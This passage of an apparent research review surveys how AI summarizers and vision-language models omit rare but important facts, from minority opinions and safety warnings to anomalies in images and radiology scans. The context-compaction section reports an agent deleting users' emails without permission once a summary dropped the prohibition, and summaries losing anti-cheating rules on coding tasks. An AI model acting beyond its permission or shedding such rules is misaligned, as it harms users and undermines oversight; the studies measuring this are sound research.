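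On sets of eight Amazon reviews, about three quarters of GPT-4's summaries were unfair by the 80% rule. Each review is an eighth of the source and there are five possible star ratings, so a summary fails easily. On restaurant reviews, which had three categories (positive, neutral and negative), 39% were unfair. Adding a definition of fairness to the instructions helped slightly. In a test on tweets about an allergy drug, it reduced the share of GPT-3.5's summaries that were unfair from 51% to 47%.

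Lei, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization*, scored product reviews and their summaries from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Summaries by an older system differed from their sources by 0.29 on average, those by GPT-4 by 0.17 and those by people by 0.14. The older system tended to be too positive, possibly because it had learned from mostly positive reviews. When the researchers trained a smaller model with a reward for matching the source's score, its average difference fell from 0.18 to 0.15. In one example, the model's summary of hiking boot reviews contained only praise before this training but also mentioned blisters afterwards. However, the score is not very sensitive to rare complaints. The charger summary with only praise would differ from its source by about 0.05, less than the 0.14 average for summaries by people.

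*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) combines opinions outside the summarizing model. A program records what each film critic thinks of the plot, the acting and five other aspects. It then finds the overall position that differs least from the critics' views, and a language model puts that position into words. Another model rated how well the summaries preserved disagreement, on a scale from 1 to 10. A small Llama model scored 1.2 when it combined the reviews itself and 6.4 with the new method. GPT-5's score fell from 6.7 to 5.1, so strong models may not need this help.

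Whether the merged position reflects the charger fires would depend on which aspects the program records. If it recorded only overall satisfaction and added up the disagreements, "satisfied" would conflict with 5 reviewers and "dissatisfied" with 95, so the merged position would be "satisfied" and would not reflect the fires. If safety were a separate aspect that only the five mentioned, the merged position on safety would be negative.

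Summarizers that read only a sample of the reviews can also lose a minority view before they start writing. A random sample of eight of the 100 charger reviews has a 65% chance of containing none of the five fire reports. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (Marozzo and Iannicelli, 2026) proposes choosing reviews so that each sentiment and topic keeps its share. The basic method multiplies that share by the sample size and rounds the result. With a sample of 20, it would reserve one place for a fire report. With a sample of eight, the result would be 0.4, which rounds to zero, so the method would exclude every fire report. A minimum of one review per topic would prevent this.

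### Warnings, incident reports and logs

Few published studies directly test whether summaries preserve safety warnings in incident reports or system logs. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis, describes work that used standard word-overlap scores to evaluate explanations of logs. Omitting one line about a failing disk would barely change such a score, much as losing a small lesion barely changes PSNR. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) compares AI situation reports with ones written by people.

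*Natural Language Processing of Aviation Occurrence Reports for Safety Management* (2023) describes an early model that generated the probable causes of accidents. For one landing accident, investigators had listed a wet runway and a gust of wind as factors, but the model's output included only the wind. The paper attributes the model's high overlap scores partly to the reports' similar wording and content, which means a model can score well by generating a typical report.

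*Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026) describes a summary that said a patient's blood pressure had stayed within normal limits, although one systolic reading was 177 and the alarm threshold was 140. The researchers caught the error by comparing the summary with a list of readings that crossed fixed thresholds. The same check would work for many machine logs, because a program can find the abnormal values without a human expert.

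The most direct evidence comes from AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in many steps. When an agent's history grows too long, a model summarizes it and the agent continues from the summary. This is called context compaction. A prohibition, like a warning, may appear only once and still matter a great deal.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30. The summary had kept the prohibition in only 25 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 2 of those, compared with 28 of the other 75. In a broader test of several summarizing methods, the summaries kept only 17% of such instructions on average. A separate program that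 collected the instructions and attached them to the summary preserved more than 90%.

More capable models also lose instructions when they summarize. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. The first summary dropped about one of the three rules on average, and by the tenth about two were missing. In records of real programming sessions, summaries lost instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they lost descriptions of what to build. Summarizing more often barely changed the task scores of the two models with the largest context windows, so those scores did not reveal the missing rules.

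### Preference and coverage

In several earlier studies, readers preferred AI summaries to human ones, and some researchers have concluded that summarization is largely solved. To test this view, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five kinds of material. People rated separate qualities of the summaries and also ranked them overall.

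On a five-point scale, human summaries scored 0.17–0.51 points higher than the models' for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13–0.25 points higher for coherence. People in this study also ranked the human summary above each model's in 66–90% of comparisons, but a reader who values smooth prose could prefer a summary that contains less of the important information.

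Brevity doesn't explain the difference in informativeness, because the human summaries were shorter relative to their sources. But informativeness is a general impression, so it doesn't show whether a summary left out a rare but important fact.

Human summaries aren't always more complete than a model's. Zhang and colleagues found that 92–95% of human summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair by the 80% rule, compared with 68–93% of GPT-3.5's, depending on how they matched the text to its source. A model trained on such summaries can learn to leave out minority views, and a test that uses them as the correct answers can fail to penalize the omission.

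## Models that describe images in words

A model that describes images in words can replace an unusual feature with the usual one. For example, it may describe a dog with five legs as having four, even when the picture is clear. Researchers have measured this error with altered pictures of familiar things, and models from 2026 still make it often. In radiology, the same tendency can produce a fluent report of a healthy chest for a patient with a disease, partly because of the reports these models learn from.

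### From image patches to words

A vision-language model usually combines two trained networks, an image encoder and a language model. The image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting layer converts these lists into image tokens, which have the same format as the tokens that represent words. The language model receives the image tokens together with the question and writes the answer.

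The language model has usually learned from a huge amount of text in which dogs have four legs. This strong prior can outweigh clear evidence in the picture, as in the earlier example of a tumour seen once in a thousand training cases. A real network, however, doesn't separate the prior from the evidence as Bayes' rule does. A one-word answer also omits the rejected option entirely, whereas a posterior mean would at least show a faint tumour.

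### Five-legged animals and four-striped logos

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3. They altered pictures of familiar things, for example by adding a leg to an animal or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and asked the models to count. All five models answered every question correctly on the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the number in the unaltered picture. Their accuracy was lowest on animals with an extra leg, at 2.12%.

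The average slightly overstates how well the models counted. One of the seven tasks consisted of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored 50.87%, about the same as guessing. Without that task, the average falls to 11.4%. People didn't always find the test easy either, scoring between about 45% and 96% under a time limit.

The models also did badly when they only had to notice the change. On questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", their accuracy fell from 100% on the original pictures to 25.11% on the altered ones. A model that always answered yes would score 100% on the originals and 0% on the altered pictures, so a tendency to say yes may explain part of this drop, but it can't explain the counting errors.

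The encoder's output evidently still contained the extra leg, because a simple classifier given only this output counted legs with 95.26% accuracy. The makers of the five tested models don't release their encoders, so this result presumably comes from open models. If it also holds for the tested models, the language model lost the information about the leg, which would be anomaly erasure in the strict sense.

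Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%, which suggests that familiar surroundings prompted the usual answer. The expected number can also come from the image itself rather than from training. In grids where the number of marks followed a regular pattern except in one cell, the models counted that cell correctly only 22.44% of the time. They gave the number that fit the pattern almost twice as often.

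### Newer models and other anomalies

Vo and colleagues saw similar results with GPT-5 and Grok-4. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna from mid-2026, on 554 pairs of pictures. Each pair showed a normal and an altered version of the same thing, such as a car with four wheels and one with six. People picked the right count from four options for 97.5% of the altered pictures. The models averaged 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones.

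Sonnet 5 scored 96.9% on normal pictures but only 47.5% on altered ones. Two open models did better on the altered pictures, Gemma-4-31B with 64.6% and Qwen3.8-27B with 62.1%. Across all 16 models, 77% of the wrong answers gave the usual count, compared with the third expected from random choices among the three wrong options.

The higher average doesn't show that models improved from 17% to 50% in a year, because the pictures differ. Alzahrani and colleagues mostly used small numbers and often made larger changes, such as giving a giraffe five heads. Their scores may also understate what current models can do, because they switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning in the main test and more capable models have come out since.

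They then tried four ways to make the models rely more on the picture:

| Change | Models | Gain on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring everything except the parts to count | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Warning that some pictures are altered | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 4 | 3.8 points |
| More attention to the parts to count | 14 | 3.3 points |

Attention weights determine how much each token contributes to the answer. The researchers multiplied the weights of the relevant image tokens by 2 or 3, then rescaled all the weights to add up to 1. Tripling the weights of tokens that had 10% of the attention would raise their share to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9) = 25%. This adds no information, so any improvement must come from evidence the model already had. The gain of 3.3 points is an upper estimate, because the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model. Even so, none of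 the four changes brought the models close to human accuracy.

Models gave the usual count for 64–67% of pictures with a part removed and 22–36% of pictures with a part added. A model that reports four legs on a three-legged dog erases the anomaly and hallucinates a leg.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *CDH-Bench*, tested other kinds of anomaly as well. Their 300 pairs of pictures include unusual properties, such as a blue banana, and unusual relations, such as a mouse hunting a cat. They measure how much of a model's normal accuracy disappears on the altered pictures:

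relative loss = (accuracy on normal pictures − accuracy on altered pictures) / accuracy on normal pictures.

For the CounterCount averages, this would be (91.6 − 49.5)/91.6, or 46%. Chen and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and report that even strong ones frequently gave the normal answer. Alzahrani and colleagues object that some of the pictures are ambiguous. All three tests use artificial pictures, so they don't show how often such errors occur with ordinary photographs.

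### Reports that can be written without the scan

Most of a radiology report is routine. Bumgardner, Klusty and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum-Driven 3D CT Report Generation*, estimate that about 90% of the text in chest CT reports describes normal anatomy. During training, a model predicts each token of a real report, and its loss is the average of

−log p(token | scan, preceding tokens).

The statement that the windpipe is open appears in so many reports that a language model can predict it without the scan, but the model needs the scan to predict a disease. Bumgardner and colleagues argue that training on full reports therefore mostly rewards typical text and teaches the model to ignore the image.

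Routine text dominates the training signal only while the model is still learning to predict it, or if its wording stays hard to predict. The signal from each correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so it fades as the model learns. Suppose 90 routine tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and 10 tokens about a disease each have a probability of 0.5. The routine tokens contribute 90 × 0.01 = 0.9 and the disease tokens 10 × 0.5 = 5. But by the time the model has learned the routine text, it may already have learned to ignore the image.

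To test the idea, the researchers trained a model on text that described only the abnormalities in each scan, with one short sentence for healthy patients. They scored it by

F1 = 2 · precision · sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity),

where precision is the share of reported findings that are real. They averaged F1 over 18 abnormalities, which another program extracted from the generated reports. The best F1 rose from 0.304 to 0.427. In earlier runs, it had peaked within four passes through the training data and then collapsed to about 0.15, but now it stayed above 0.40.

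Doctors also need to know what is normal, so the researchers then trained the model on full reports again. They froze the parts that feed the image into the language model and limited changes to the rest. The model's F1 on 2,984 scans was 0.429, whereas attempts without freezing had reached only 0.27–0.30. Text about normal findings seems to do less harm once the model has learned to use the scan.

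The model still made many errors. Its average sensitivity was higher than that of the best earlier system (52.4% versus 42.9%), but its precision was lower (38.9% versus 49.1%). Even the least common of the 18 abnormalities occurred in 7% of the scans, so these results provide little evidence about rare diseases.

To check whether the reports depended on the patient, the researchers also gave the model image tokens from someone else's scan. In a sample of 304 scans, this reduced F1 from 0.222 to 0.122 before the model returned to training on full reports, and from 0.190 to 0.119 afterwards. The model therefore used the scan, though perhaps somewhat less after the extra training. Developers could run the same check on other report-writing models.

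### Adding normal sentences instead

Gulluk and Gevaert (2026), in *SemEnrich*, took the opposite approach with chest X-rays. They argue that radiologists often leave out normal observations, so the training reports contain too few of them. Their program adds some back:

1. It groups sentences with similar meanings, such as different ways of describing normal lung volumes.
2. A language model labels each group as normal or abnormal.
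3. The program treats two groups as compatible if they appear together often enough, in at least three reports.
4. It adds sentences from normal groups that are compatible with one another and with everything already in the report.

The researchers left the test reports unchanged. The table shows average scores for five language models, on a scale from 0 to 100. The disease score compares 14 labels with those of the real report, and the content score compares the observations and how they relate to one another.

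| Training reports | Disease score (CheXbert) | Content score (RadGraph) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.0 | 25.7 |
| Compatible normal sentences added | 36.9 | 27.6 |
| Random sentences added | 28.2 | 22.9 |

Random sentences made both scores worse, so the benefit didn't come from longer reports alone. But the evidence for better disease detection is weak, because the table shows the best of five ways to group the sentences, and the other four all lowered the average disease score.

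The two studies don't directly conflict. Bumgardner and colleagues measured only whether the model reported abnormalities, while the content score also counts correct descriptions of normal anatomy. The CT reports were also already about 90% normal text, while the X-ray reports, according to Gulluk and Gevaert, had too little normal text. As with translated brain scans, the best change to the training mix may depend on what it already contains. Researchers could compare the two kinds of text directly by training the same model on the same scans with each and counting the diseases it misses.

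### Diseases missing from the training reports

Radiologists sometimes leave out abnormal findings, as summaries of hospital records do. For example, a radiologist checking the position of an intensive-care patient's tube may not mention a slightly enlarged heart. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) call this omission noise. They asked two radiologists to review chest X-rays and compared the findings with the original reports.

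| Finding | Missing from the original report |
|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 14 of 32 (43.8%) |
| Partly collapsed lung | 21 of 55 (38.2%) |
| Fluid around the lungs | 16 of 142 (11.3%) |

A finding counted as present if either radiologist considered it at least probable, so some of the omissions may be doubtful cases. The 43.8% is also uncertain because it comes from only 32 patients, which gives a 95% interval of about 28% to 61%.

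These omissions create a risk for SemEnrich, which often adds a statement that the heart is normal in size. Among the 195 X-rays whose reports didn't mention an enlarged heart, the two radiologists found 14 that showed one. If the rate were the same in the SemEnrich data, about one in 14 of these added statements would be false, and an omission in the training report would become an error.

Kobayashi and colleagues used preference training to handle findings that the original reports leave out. A separate language model edits a generated report into two versions, one that mentions a finding and one that doesn't. The report-writing model then learns to give a higher probability to the version that fits the patient. Ordinary preference training would treat every finding missing from the original report as absent and teach the model to omit it.

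The researchers instead treat these cases as unknown. Let α be the true share of patients with the finding. Let P and N be the average loss for preferring the version without it, among patients who have the finding and patients who don't. The average over all patients is αP + (1 − α)N, so

(1 − α)N = average over all patients − αP.

This gives the correct contribution from healthy patients without identifying them individually. Suppose 20% of patients have the finding, P is 2 and N is 0.2. The average over all patients is 0.56, and subtracting 0.2 × 2 leaves 0.16, which is 0.8 × 0.2.

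The method needs a good estimate of α. It also estimates P from patients whose reports mention the finding, which assumes that these patients resemble those whose reports omit it. In an experiment that met both conditions, the researchers deleted mentions of a finding at random from up to 30% of the positive reports. Sensitivity stayed at 76–77% with the correction and fell steadily without it.

On 500 real X-rays labelled by five radiologists, the correction helped models report more of the findings that the original reports had omitted, though the sample was too small to be certain of a consistent benefit. It didn't help with enlarged hearts, the finding omitted most often. A statistical test found that X-rays with a reported enlarged heart differed systematically from those with an unreported one, probably because radiologists omit mild cases more often. This violates the correction's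 assumption that reported and unreported cases are alike.

### When training separates matching findings

The encoder kept the anomaly in the leg-counting test, but radiology encoders may lose more because many learn by matching scans with reports. In a batch of 128 pairs, the encoder must match each image with its own report and treat the other 127 reports as wrong, even though a statement such as "no pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lungs) is true of many patients.

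In *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining*, Gao, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built an artificial data set, CLEVR-Radiology, to test whether this overlap alone can disrupt training. Each image contains two cubes, a sphere and a cylinder. Their colours, sizes and materials stand in for medical findings, and each of these attributes has one normal value and several abnormal ones. A program generates sentences and reports that describe them, so the researchers know which statements are true of which images.

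Training failed in the same two ways as on real X-rays. With moderate batches, the encoder's ability to recognize findings improved and then declined, even though the training loss kept falling. With batches of 4,096, the encoder never did much better than guessing.

The decline occurs because an encoder can reduce its loss only so far by using the findings. If a sentence fits m images in a batch, an encoder that uses only the findings can give the paired image a probability of at most 1/m, so its loss can't fall below log m. In batches of 128 real X-rays, "no lung opacity" fitted about 85 images besides its own, which makes the limit log 86 = 4.45, not far below the 4.85 for random guessing. To reduce the loss further, the encoder has to rely on irrelevant details, such as medical devices or markers at the edge of the image. On real X-rays, its accuracy at locating an enlarged heart fell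 from 39% to 21% as training continued.

Gao and colleagues corrected the training by counting a text as a match whenever its statements are true of the image. With single sentences, this brought the AUROC on the artificial images close to 100%. On real X-rays, it raised the average AUROC for 14 labels at the end of training from 66.5% to 81.4%, using much the same labels for the correction as for the test. With a different set of labels, the average AUROC was 75.8%.

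Rare findings produce fewer false mismatches. For example, "fracture" fitted only about two other images in a batch of 128. Gao and colleagues argue that these errors still matter disproportionately, because the encoder has so few examples of a rare finding to learn from. They tested how well the encoder recognized and located findings, and they list report writing among the uses to evaluate next.
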